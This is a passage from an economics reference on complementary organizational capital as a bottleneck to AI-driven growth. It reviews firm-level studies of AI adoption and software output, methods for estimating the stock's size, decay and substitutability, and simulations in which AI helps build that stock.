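In the model, such information raises ω, the share of investment made by firms that know what to build. It is likely to be a cheap part of complementary capital because a case study costs no more to write if a thousand firms read it. If case studies raised the chance that one of the insurer's yearly redesigns works by 44%, from 10% to 14.4%, its average wait for a successful one would fall from ten years to about seven. (The experiment measured uses found and not redesigns that worked, so this is only a rough guide.)

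But the insurer would still have to clean its databases, retrain its clerks and persuade supervisors to give up their power to approve decisions. A startup has few old records, few employees and a founder who can change procedures quickly, so it shows the effect of information when the other obstacles are small. Large firms can also already buy similar advice from consultants, so free case studies would probably teach them less. On the other hand, a large firm has many more departments where it could overlook a use for AI.

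Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, giving a randomly chosen group a business mentor powered by GPT-4 and the rest a standard guide. They did not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. The participants, the model and the advice all differed from those in the startup experiment, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the different results.

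### Large listed companies

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score what 510 large US companies said about AI in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. A company scores 1 if it mentions no AI use of its own, 3 if AI is part of particular products or processes, 4 if it uses AI in production with an expected financial return, and 5 if AI is used throughout its operations and strategy. In 2025, 10% of companies scored 4 and 11% scored 5.

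Most of the advanced users are technology companies, and insurers are much further behind. Of the insurers in the index in 2025, 61% were at the stage of pilots or use in particular products, 9% used AI in production, and none had integrated it deeply.

Among technology companies, profits follow a J-shape across the scores. The average net profit margin was 14.4% for companies with no AI use, 12.4% for those with a score of 3 and 17.4% for those with a score of 5. Outside technology, the researchers found only 19 cases of deep integration, too few for a useful comparison.

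These averages compare different companies in different years and don't follow one company as it reorganizes. Meta has a score of 5 and was highly profitable long before generative AI, so its margin is weak evidence of what deep integration would do for a bank. Yu and colleagues make no causal claim. Their scores match other data on which industries use AI most, with correlations of 0.76 with a Census Bureau survey and 0.87 with 2025 payment records. But these correlations don't test whether the scores rank companies correctly within an industry.

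They find no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, which might be expected to rise along with profits if deep integration made companies more productive. But revenue per employee is a crude measure of productivity. A company that cuts its spending on suppliers becomes more efficient without earning more revenue per employee, while one that outsources half its work appears more productive even if nothing has improved. The result therefore neither confirms nor rules out a gain in TFP.

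Other data on firms look more favourable. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, cites a study of EU and US firms in 2019–2024 that found about 4% higher labour productivity among adopters, mostly at large firms. The gain came through capital deepening (more capital per worker), so it is compatible with unchanged or even lower TFP. In France, Calvino and Fontanelli attribute most of AI users' productivity advantage to productive firms being more likely to adopt AI. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reports that the exception was firms that developed AI themselves. Those firms may have built more of the complementary skills, but they may also have been unusual in ways the data don't capture.

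Firms that already have AI are using much more of it. *How Organizations Use AI*, by researchers at OpenAI and two business-school academics, reports that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of the increase came from organizations that had adopted it by June 2025. The most common uses were writing, communication and summarizing information, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior staff.

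The amount of text measures how much work people give to AI, so its growth is closer to growth in X than in complementary capital, B. A clerk who drafts letters with ChatGPT raises the figure without changing how the insurer handles claims. Heavy use may still help build the stock if staff discover better procedures, but the records can't show whether they do.

### More code and few more releases

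Software developers have used AI heavily for longer than most workers, and they leave detailed records of each stage of their work. A developer writes code and saves a set of changes as a "commit", then opens a "pull request" to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the product. Finally, the team publishes a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect on each stage, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched every developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

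| Measure of work | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI multiplied the amount of code by 17, but releases rose by only 30%. The usual comparison, between 180% more commits and 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates the drop because only the 180% includes agents that work unattended. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate those agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

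Demirer and colleagues infer that people slow down the later stages, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. In the equal-weights model, that elasticity would cap output at 1.26 times its starting level, however much AI labour there was. They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Either the extra apps aren't very good or users need more time to find them.

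The delay could come from a shortage of reviewers' time or from the way firms organize reviewing. Only the second is a shortage of complementary capital. If reviewers' time is the limit, the model should have human labour as the scarce input, as Jones and Tonetti's does. According to Eastwood, Demirer blames workflows designed before AI and suggests smaller teams and more people on the final stages. Making those changes would add to B.

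*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the firm paid for AI tools without a spending limit. It reached the target in the tenth month. Output per developer hardly changed when the order went out, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as that person used it more.

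This pattern could reflect learning by running the system, but it could also reflect better AI. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate the models' effects from those of practice. Their main estimate is that AI raised a typical user's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give estimates of roughly 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

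The gain also varied with the age of the code. In repositories created since 2022 it was 44%, while in older ones it was 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This gap resembles the one between young and old factories, but newer code also used more modern programming tools, so age may not be the cause.

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Changing the procedure therefore eased the shortage of reviewers' time within months. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise.

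That is evidence against a slow-growing stock, at least in a firm that already sells software and welcomes AI. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case and its gains as an upper limit. It is also unclear whether the new procedure is as good as the old one. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and counts of reversed changes miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. AI reviewing also may not relieve the remaining human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that surveyed developers who used it were no less likely to struggle with the volume of reviews.

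*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.5 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but doesn't measure how much usable software resulted. It also finds nearly two million public files of project instructions for coding agents. These files are a rare form of complementary capital that anyone can count, because they record know-how that developers used to keep in their heads. However, the count doesn't distinguish a file with one obvious sentence from one that draws on a year's experience.

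### From single firms to the whole economy

Kim, Kim and Koning's experiment is the clearest evidence that complements matter, because startups with equal access to AI earned very different amounts once some of them knew more about using it. In other studies, results also vary with complements, such as a plant's age, its management practices or how a team reviews code. But all of these studies compare firms, workers or periods, while a simulation needs the total stock of complements and the rate at which the whole economy can add to it.

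Comparisons between firms miss anything that affects them all. If every insurer improves its procedures at the same rate, none gains on the others, so a study comparing them would find no effect even though the industry's stock had grown. A study can also err in the other direction, finding a large benefit when reorganized firms win customers from the rest and total output stays the same. Adding up the results of separate studies would carry both errors into the simulation.

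The speeds are also hard to combine. The software company changed its reviewing in under a year, while factories that used AI in 2017 had gained little from it four years later. The gap may partly reflect better technology, since the factories were using the AI of the 2010s, and partly the difference between changing a digital workflow and rebuilding a production line. Neither study measures what firms spent on reorganizing, so neither shows whether spending more would have helped.

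Even a precisely measured dip in output would leave the size of the stock unknown. Suppose adopting AI reduces a firm's output by 2% because it damages complementary capital, with everything else unchanged and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If that capital has a weight of one half in production, the firm has lost about 4% of its stock. If the weight is 7%, the figure implied by Violante's calculation for IT, it has lost about 23%. The first firm could replace its loss within months, while the second might need years, even though output fell by the same amount in both.

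## How the size, decay and substitutability of the stock could be estimated

To add complementary capital to a simulation, a modeller must choose five numbers: how much of it firms have at the start, what share of output it earns, how fast it decays, how much extra it costs to build quickly, and how easily AI labour can replace it. Economists can estimate the first four for intangible capital in general, but not for the part that AI needs. They have very little evidence on the fifth, the elasticity of substitution, which matters most for long-run growth.

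### Adding up what firms spend

Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth*, estimate intangible capital from what firms spend on things such as research, brands, training and reorganization. They count the part of this spending that should stay useful for years as investment, and depreciate the accumulated total like other capital. By their estimate, US statistics for 2003 left out as much as $800 billion of investment and more than $3 trillion of capital. The missing capital was equal to about a quarter of that year's GDP.

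Those two figures imply a rate of decay. When a stock grows steadily, the ratio of investment to the stock equals the depreciation rate plus the growth rate. Here that ratio is about 27%, so if the missing stock was growing by 5 or 6% a year, it was losing about a fifth of its value annually.

Much of this spending is wages, so estimating it requires data on how staff spend their time. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of about 400 British firms on how much time employees spent developing and organizing data and software. The answers imply that firms invest about 10% of market-sector output in data, 4% in software and 15% in all intangibles. That leaves almost nothing for research, design, brands and training unless the categories overlap, and other work by some of the same economists suggests that they do.

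Unlike the multiplier from share prices, a cost-based estimate doesn't rise when investors get excited. But it values a failed reorganization the same as a successful one. If the insurer spends $1.5 million rewriting its claims procedure and then abandons the new version, the method still adds $1.5 million to its capital.

### Counting a share of overheads

Few firms publish what they spend on training or reorganization, but listed companies do report their overheads. Peters and Taylor (2016), in *Intangible capital and the investment-q relation*, therefore treat 30% of overheads as investment in organizational capital and assume that the stock loses 20% of its value a year:

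organizational capital = 0.8 × last year's stock + 0.3 × this year's overheads

Peters and Taylor apply this method to US firms from 1975 to 2011, add research and purchased intangibles, and find that 43% of the average firm's capital is intangible. About three-quarters of that is organizational. The measure is crude but has some validity. They cite earlier work showing that firms with more organizational capital score higher on management quality and more often warn investors about losing key staff.

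The assumed depreciation rate greatly affects the result. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on overheads and counts $30 million of that as investment.

| Assumed depreciation | Stock after 5 years of spending | Stock after many decades |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $123m | $300m |
| 20% | $101m | $150m |
| 40% | $69m | $75m |

For a company with a long history of spending, the estimate of the stock at the lowest depreciation rate is four times the estimate at the highest. After only five years of spending, it is less than twice as large, because less of the spending has had time to depreciate. Firms have only recently started reorganizing around AI, so the size of the AI-specific stock depends less on the depreciation rate than on how much of their spending should count as investment.

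The 30% share has a weak basis. According to *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices* (Ewens, Peters and Wang, 2019), it comes from a study of six pharmaceutical companies in 2006. Ewens and colleagues re-estimate it from 1,523 acquisitions and 481 bankruptcies. An acquirer must record the intangibles it buys at market value. The researchers subtract estimated overpayment and merger gains from those values, then compare the result with what the acquired firm had spent on research and overheads. Their average share is 28%, close to the old figure, but it ranges from 20% for consumer companies to 51% in healthcare.

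Their data can't separate this share from the depreciation rate. If overheads are constant, then

stock = (share counted as investment ÷ depreciation rate) × overheads

so a share of 28% with depreciation of 20% gives the same stock as 56% with 40%, namely 1.4 years of overheads. Ewens and colleagues simply assume 20%. When they try other rates, the estimated share moves to compensate and the stock hardly changes. Acquisition prices are therefore better evidence of how large the stock is than of how fast it decays.

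Only part of this stock is complementary capital for AI. Overhead spending also covers advertising and know-how tied to the procedures that AI would replace. Many firms using AI have built little complementary capital of their own so far. *AI, Productivity, and Work*, which reports a survey of US executives, describes adoption as widespread but shallow, with most adopters renting intangible capital from upstream providers. An insurer that rents a claims model is renting AI labour, and the rent adds nothing to its own stock of procedures and trained clerks.

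### The share of output it earns

In a model that sets B to 1 at the start, the size of the stock matters mainly through the share of output it earns. If the stock earns a normal return, that share is

share = (stock ÷ annual output) × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

Violante's stock is worth 35% of output. Multiplying that by the sum of 4% interest and 16% depreciation gives its 7% share of income. At 40% depreciation, the same stock would have to earn about 15% of income to be worth maintaining. A modeller who chooses the stock's size, depreciation rate and income share separately will usually get values that are inconsistent with each other.

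Bontadini and colleagues provide an upper limit for the share. They divide the economy into an "upstream" part that produces intangibles, including the innovation done inside ordinary firms, and a "downstream" part that uses them to make everything else. AI raises TFP upstream. That adds to output directly, and it also makes intangibles cheaper, so downstream firms use more of them. The extra annual growth in labour productivity is

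extra growth = share × advantage + (share ÷ labour's share of income) × advantage

where "share" is the intangible sector's share of output and "advantage" is how much faster its TFP grows than everyone else's. For the United States they use a share of 15%, an advantage of 2.5 percentage points and a labour share of 60%. The result is 0.375 + 0.625, or 1 percentage point a year. For Europe, with a share of 10% and an advantage of 1 point, it is about 0.3 points.

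The advantage is the least certain of these inputs. TFP in US software industries grew 2.1 points faster than in business as a whole in 2012–17 and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues suggest attributing the difference to generative AI, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so most of the second period came before firms could have used it much.

Their framework also can't show a bottleneck. It counts both AI software and reorganized procedures as intangible capital, so one can't fall behind the other. The calculation keeps the intangible share fixed however cheap intangibles become, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. They lower the American share from 18% to 15% partly because they recognize that it might fall. They also say that the model doesn't cover how long the gains take to arrive, but they expect a milder J-curve than with earlier technologies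 because AI runs on hardware and internet connections that firms already have. That is a good reason to expect firms to get access to AI quickly, but not to expect them to reorganize quickly.

### Whether new models make old procedures obsolete

AI developers release new models several times a year, and a procedure that a firm designed around one model may not suit the next. Nobody seems to have measured how much complementary capital firms lose this way. The closest evidence is an estimate by Ewens and colleagues that research capital in high-tech companies loses 42% of its value a year, compared with 28% in official US figures. Knowledge about products isn't the same as knowledge about procedures, but the estimate shows how quickly know-how can age in a fast-moving industry.

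The parts of the stock probably decay at different rates. Of the insurer's $12 million, $5 million went on clean data and new decision rights, which are useful whichever model it uses. The other $7 million went on linking software, written procedures and training, which all depend partly on the model. If the first group loses 10% of its value a year and the second 30%, the whole stock loses 22%. If frequent model releases raise the second rate to 60%, the whole stock loses 39%.

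The faster the stock decays, the larger the share of investment that goes to replacing what is lost. In the earlier example, AI labour jumps to 100, the elasticity is 0.5, and the economy invests 20% of its output in B, with no adjustment costs.

| Depreciation of B | Share of output needed to keep B at 1 after the jump | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10.8 |
| 30% | 15% | 4.8 |
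| 40% | 20% | 1.9 |

At 40% depreciation, the stock can't grow, however good AI becomes. Output in this example never exceeds twice B, so investing a fifth of it adds at most 40% of B, all of which depreciation uses up. Firms could invest more, and the equal weights exaggerate the investment needed to maintain the stock, but it would still be large with realistic weights. For a stock worth 35% of annual output, raising depreciation from 20% to 40% raises that investment from 7% of output to 14%. American firms currently invest about 18% of output in intangibles of every kind.

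New models may be less destructive than this. Suppose the insurer's clerks check every letter because the old model sometimes produced false policy numbers. If the new model doesn't, the checking procedure loses its value, but the insurer doesn't need to replace it. A modeller who raises depreciation for cases like this, while leaving the need for B unchanged, will overstate the bottleneck. At He and colleagues' software company, the gains from AI kept growing through three model releases, so the company doesn't seem to have had to start again each time.

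### The cost of building it quickly

Peters and Taylor estimate adjustment costs from how much more firms invest when their market value rises relative to their capital, a sign of good opportunities. A weak response suggests that fast expansion is expensive. Intangible investment responds about half as strongly as physical investment, which implies that the part of the cost that rises with speed is about twice as large for intangibles.

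They measure both kinds of investment against a firm's total capital, whereas φ measures each kind against its own stock. On that basis the ratio is nearer 1.5, because intangibles are the smaller part of the total. *GATE*'s default adjustment cost for ordinary capital corresponds to a φ of about 1, so φ for complementary capital would be about 1.5, well below the 10 used earlier for illustration. In the example with 20% depreciation, a φ of 1.5 gives output of 9.1 after ten years, compared with 10.8 without adjustment costs and about 6 when φ is 10.

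This estimate is probably too low for a rapid reorganization around AI, because it comes from ordinary years in which most firms changed slowly and includes spending, such as advertising, that is easy to scale up. Peters and Taylor also assume that physical and intangible capital are perfect substitutes, so their model rules out a limiting stock, where a firm has plenty of one and too little of the other. A high value to test is a φ of 18, which corresponds to the other default in *GATE*, its cost for chips. At that value, output after ten years is 5.1.

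### Why the elasticity is so hard to estimate

In principle, economists could estimate the elasticity of substitution from how firms change their mix of AI labour and complementary capital (B) when relative prices change. But nobody observes the price or quantity of B, so modellers borrow elasticities from elsewhere.

The borrowed elasticities range from 0.5 to 2. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) cites a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for information technology and labour, and reports that the elasticity affects its welfare results more than any other parameter. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites 0.5 to 0.7 for ordinary capital and labour in the United States, and warns that the range isn't specific to AI capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* assumes 2 for AI capital and labour. None of these values describes how easily a better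 model makes up for a bad claims procedure, because they all describe how easily machines replace people.

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, come closer by estimating an elasticity for AI itself. The quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, and the response to this fall helps show how well AI capital substitutes for a combination of skilled workers and equipment. They estimate the elasticity at 0.89, with a 95% range of roughly 0.84 to 0.96 after allowing for uncertainty in two values they had fixed in advance. The range doesn't account for doubts about the data, which use computers and related equipment as a proxy for AI capital, and the conditions specific to AI apply only from 2013. The model also omits complementary capital. If firms bought less AI than they wanted because their procedures weren't ready, the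 shortfall would appear in the estimate as poor substitution between AI and skilled workers.

Output data don't help much either, because AI labour has only recently begun to grow much faster than complementary capital. In the equal-weights model, if AI labour rises by 20% and B by 10%, output rises by 14.8% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 14.9% with an elasticity of 2. That difference is too small to detect in the data, yet the two elasticities give very different forecasts once AI labour is abundant.

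Comparing firms is also difficult because managers choose AI and reorganization together. If well-run companies have twice as much of both as badly run ones, they produce twice as much whatever the elasticity of substitution. Researchers can learn about substitution only if one input changes for reasons unrelated to the other.

### Changes that could reveal it

A new model that reaches every firm on the same day is a good candidate, because firms can't rebuild their procedures immediately. Suppose it doubles AI labour in two firms, one with a B of 1 and the other with a B of 4.

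| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain with B = 1 | Output gain with B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 30% |

The better-organized firm gains more in percentage terms only if the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Researchers have to compare percentage gains because that firm gains more in dollars whether the elasticity is below, equal to or above 1.

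*Intangible Capital Meets Skilled Labor* (Gozen and Ozkara, 2025) uses a change of this kind, Google's 2015 release of TensorFlow, a free software library for building AI models. Productivity gains were concentrated in firms with both a lot of intangible capital and workers with AI skills. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern if TensorFlow increased AI use equally in all firms. It probably didn't, since firms without AI engineers had little use for the library. A study of today's models would need records of how much each firm used them before and after a release.

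A randomized experiment would be more convincing. A follow-up to Kim, Kim and Koning's startup trial could randomly assign firms to get extra AI credits, help with reorganization, both or neither. If extra credits raised output by a larger percentage among firms that also got help, that would suggest an elasticity below 1, and the size of the difference would help to measure it. The trial would have to run long enough for the reorganization to take effect.

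Even a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution within firms would be wrong for a model with one stock for the whole economy. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a 1955 result in which firms that can't substitute one input for another add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1. Customers also raise the economy's elasticity when they leave a badly organized insurer for a well-organized one. A modeller using a single stock should therefore test higher elasticities than studies of firms suggest.

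### Whether the bottleneck is there to produce a familiar answer

Potlogea and Ho made the frictions in *GATE* optional because they worried about forcing a model towards a chosen answer. That worry applies more strongly to complementary capital, because there is so little evidence on its elasticity.

The worry is justified, but leaving out complementary capital is also an assumption, either that AI doesn't need the stock or that every firm has enough of it on the day a model comes out. The insurer's experience would be hard to reconcile with either. *GATE* already contains a bottleneck between tasks, and Epoch AI based the bottleneck's default strength on published evidence and expert opinion. Complementary capital can meet the same standard, although the evidence for it is weaker.

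Peters and Taylor faced a similar choice and argued that an imperfect measure of intangible capital is better than setting it to zero. They could check this against data. Market values explained 4% of the variation in aggregate US investment when they left intangibles out and 61% when they put them in. (The comparison flatters the new measure somewhat, because the two regressions explain different kinds of investment.)

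Before using a growth model to forecast AI, a modeller could also test it by fixing its parameters and running it on the spread of computers, where the outcome is known. The test is worth running because models can fail it, as an earlier version of Basu and Fernald's did on British data. Publishing the parameter ranges before the first AI forecast would make them harder to adjust afterwards.

### Values to test

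| Parameter | Weak bottleneck | Middle | Strong bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial stock, as a share of annual output | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Depreciation per year | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Share of output earned, at 4% interest | 2% | 12% | 23% |
| Adjustment cost, φ | 1.5 | 10 | 18 |
| Elasticity of substitution with AI labour | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The low value for the stock allows for firms that rent their AI and have reorganized little. The middle value is Violante's figure for the complements of earlier information technology, and the high value is the bottom of the range he cited for all intangible capital. Depreciation ranges from the rate usually assumed for organizational capital to the rate estimated for high-tech research. The share of output is calculated from the stock and the depreciation rate, so it needs recalculating whenever either changes. At the strong end, this share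 exceeds the 18% of output that American firms invest in all intangibles, so that end is better treated as a stress test than as a likely case.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and B held constant, a hundredfold rise in everything else multiplies output by about 30 using the share at the weak end, 8 using the middle share and 4 using the share at the strong end.

Four values of the elasticity are worth testing. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks, and 0.7 lies within the ranges for older technology and labour. Luduvice and Pinheiro's value is 0.89, and they also test 1.2, which is worth including because the data can't yet rule out that AI will learn to work around bad procedures. Testing only values below 1 assumes that growth will eventually slow to the pace of B.

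## What happens in the model when AI builds the stock

Almost all the evidence on complementary capital comes from stocks that people built, because earlier technologies such as the steam engine couldn't redesign the factories that used them. AI might be able to do this kind of work. If the insurer's model can merge the three databases, rewrite the claims procedure and coach the clerks, then better AI raises B as well as X, and the stock may not stay scarce for long.

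### A building input

To allow for this, the law of motion needs a building input, M, which measures the work that goes into making new complementary capital each year:

B(next year) = 0.9 × B + 0.15 × M

The stock loses 10% of its value a year, and one unit of building work adds 0.15. Output is again 2XB/(X + B), with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. X and B both start at 1, and X doubles every year. These numbers are illustrative and come from a simulation made for this reference. The depreciation rate is well below the 20% to 42% suggested earlier for testing, and this lower rate makes growth easier.

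The results depend on what M is. If a constant number of people do all the building, M is always 1. If AI helps but people stay essential, M is 2X/(X + 1), the output function with B replaced by a fixed human input of 1. If the economy spends 15% of its output on building and can always buy the work at the same price, M equals Y. If AI does everything, M equals X.

The case where M equals Y shows how the calculation runs. At the start X, B and Y are all 1, so M is 1 as well. One year later:

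B = 0.9 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.05

X = 2

Y = 2 × 2 × 1.05 / (2 + 1.05) = 1.377

That output becomes the next building input, so after two years:

B = 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.15 × 1.377 = 1.1516

X = 4

Y = 2 × 4 × 1.1516 / (4 + 1.1516) = 1.788

| What builds the stock | M | Output after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 | 1.72 | 2.32 | 2.65 | Never passes 3 |
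| AI helps, people essential | 2X/(X + 1) | 1.78 | 2.96 | 4.25 | Never passes 6 |
| A fixed share of output | Y | 1.79 | 3.36 | 8.53 | Grows 20% a year |
| AI alone | X | 1.90 | 8.46 | 246 | Doubles yearly, at 24% of X |

After ten years the highest output is 93 times the lowest, but after two years the gap is only about 10%, because M starts at 1 in every case and new stock takes time to build up. It would therefore be very hard to tell which case applies from output figures for the first years of an AI boom.

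The simulation also assumes that X doubles every year regardless of output. If people alone build the stock, X rises 1,024-fold while output grows to 2.65 times its starting level. AI spending then stays a constant share of output only if AI labour becomes almost 390 times cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a feedback that the simulation omits, in which higher output funds more computing power and so better AI. Adding this feedback would hardly change the result when people alone build the stock, since output would still reach 2.62 times its starting level if X had reached only 100. It would matter a great deal when AI builds the stock, because output then rises almost in proportion to X.

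### When people stay essential

If only people build the stock, B rises from 1 towards 1.5, where the 0.15 added each year just replaces what decays. Output can't exceed twice B, so it can't pass 3.

With AI's help, M rises towards 2 and B towards 3, which lifts the ceiling on output to 6. Even unlimited AI can only double each human builder's productivity, so output is now limited by the people who build the stock. If AI also helped train the builders but human teachers were still essential, the teachers would become the limit and the ceiling would be 12.

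Cunningham and colleagues find the same weakening in AI research. They measure a feedback loop by multiplying the responses along it, where each response is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1%. In one of their examples, a system needs two algorithms, which combine through a formula of the same form as 2X/(X + 1), and AI improves only one of them. Progress speeds up and then stalls because the unimproved algorithm becomes the limit. In the simulation, 1% more AI labour raises M by 0.5% at the start but by only about 0.001% after ten years.

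A ceiling can be too high to matter for a ten-year forecast, though. If human work has a weight of 10% in building instead of 50%, M can rise to 10 and output can rise to 30. Output after ten years is 14.6, well above the 8.53 reached by spending a fixed share of output, although output in that case eventually becomes higher. A modeller therefore needs to know how much of the building work is human.

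The ceiling also depends on AI being a poor substitute for the human builders. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, M is √X and there is no ceiling, although building still stops if the people leave. Output reaches 19 after ten years, and its growth settles at 41% a year, the growth rate of √X.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model something close to this for the production of AI itself. Firms make AI with two kinds of labour, one that AI can replace and one that it can't, such as machine-learning engineers. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1. In the basic version, AI replaces workers only in the rest of the economy, but in an extension it also replaces workers who make AI.

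The two versions diverge once AI has taken over all the replaceable work outside its own industry. With Jackson and Kanik's illustrative values, doubling AI productivity then raises output by 26% in the basic version. By the model's equations, the figure in the extension rises towards 59%. Output in the basic version still grows, only more slowly, although a note in the paper describes that version as stagnating. The engineers receive much of the difference. In the basic version, their wage settles at three times that of replaceable workers. In the extension, it is 25 times as high when AI productivity reaches 10, and the gap keeps widening.

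High pay of that kind would draw more people into building the stock, which weakens the assumption that their number is fixed. If the human input grows by 1% a year, the ceiling does too. But training an experienced reorganizer takes years, and there can't be more reorganizers than workers. Some of the work may stay human for longer. Jones gives the example that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In the insurer's case, AI could draft a hundred claims procedures overnight, but managers would still have to decide how much delay to accept to catch one more fraud.

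### When output pays for the building

An economy that spends a fixed share of its output on B has no ceiling, because the stock helps to pay for its own growth. Once AI labour is abundant, output is close to twice B. Spending 15% of it adds 30% to the stock each year, depreciation takes away 10%, and growth is 20%. In general,

long-run growth = 2 × share of output spent on B − depreciation

*Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo 1990) explains that such growth can continue forever without outside technical progress if the economy has a "core" of capital goods made without using, directly or indirectly, any input in fixed supply, such as land. Other goods may use land, and having more of it makes an economy richer but doesn't raise its long-run growth rate. B is the core in this case, since B produces output and output buys more B. If people remain essential, B can't be the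 core, because a fixed human input enters through M.

In Rebelo's model, a tax on investment permanently lowers growth, while a tax on consumption lowers only the level of consumption. A tax on building B also permanently lowers growth. If it makes building 25% more expensive, 15% of output buys only what 12% did before, and growth falls from 20% to 14%. A training subsidy would raise growth. If only people can build B, a subsidy has no lasting effect unless it brings in more people.

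The 20% long-run growth rate also depends heavily on depreciation. Growth falls to 10% if depreciation is 20%. At 30% depreciation, the middle value suggested earlier, growth is zero and the two ceilings fall from 3 and 6 to 1 and 2. If AI does all the building, 30% depreciation lowers output only from 24% to 21% of X, and output still doubles every year.

Steady growth at 20% also requires that building work never becomes harder to buy. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the loop from output to B and back has a strength of exactly 1, the boundary between growth that fades and growth that accelerates. A strength slightly below 1 would make little practical difference. If 1% more output could buy only 0.9% more building work, output would still rise about 59,000-fold before growth faded to zero.

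A shortage of people is a more serious problem. If the insurer and its competitors all spend their larger budgets on the same few consultants, they raise the consultants' fees and get no more work done. M then stops growing with Y, and one of the ceilings limits the economy again. M = Y therefore holds only if machines can do the work or the supply of capable people grows with the economy.

### When AI does all the building

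When M equals X, the stock B eventually doubles every year, as AI labour does. B settles at 13.6% of X, and output settles at 24% of X. If B had always kept pace with X, output would equal X. The lag in B therefore reduces output by about three-quarters at any date. Because X doubles every year, this is equivalent to a delay of about two years, and long-run growth is unaffected.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) proves a similar result for a whole economy. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires that work to expand or become infinitely valuable, and supplementary if it doesn't. If computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, even if people keep some of the supplementary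 work.

Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work helps to decide which human inputs to B matter. If the insurer's staff want a person to present the new procedure, but would adopt it without one, the presentation is supplementary. If the law requires a human actuary to test every change before it takes effect, the testing is a bottleneck, even if it uses little of the budget. An elasticity below 1 always produces a bottleneck. So does M = √X, because the human builders become infinitely valuable even though output has no ceiling.

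The result assumes that computers can eventually do everything. In response to the objection that some work, such as therapy, needs a human touch, Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for what the machine lacks. This argument may hold for services that customers can judge by their results. It is less convincing for a legal signature, which no amount of computing power can supply unless the law changes.

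Setting M equal to X also counts the same AI labour twice, once when it handles claims and again when it redesigns the claims procedure. If half of the AI labour builds and half produces, output settles at 12% of X, which delays output by another year. The best long-run division puts 73% of AI labour into building and gives output of 14.5% of X. An insurer would then use most of its AI to improve its own organization, and output would still double every year.

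People may also be essential only at first. Suppose AI helps people build the stock for the first five years and does all the building afterwards. Output after ten years is then 243, almost the same as the 246 reached when AI builds throughout, because most of the stock at that date is only a few years old. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about research, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

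But output seems to rise too fast between the two dates. It nearly quadruples in the year after the switch, from 2.96 to 11.3. The insurer would have to rebuild its whole claims operation within months, and every other firm would need a similar overhaul. The model allows this because its law of motion has no adjustment costs and lets any amount of work become finished stock within a year.

### Calendar time

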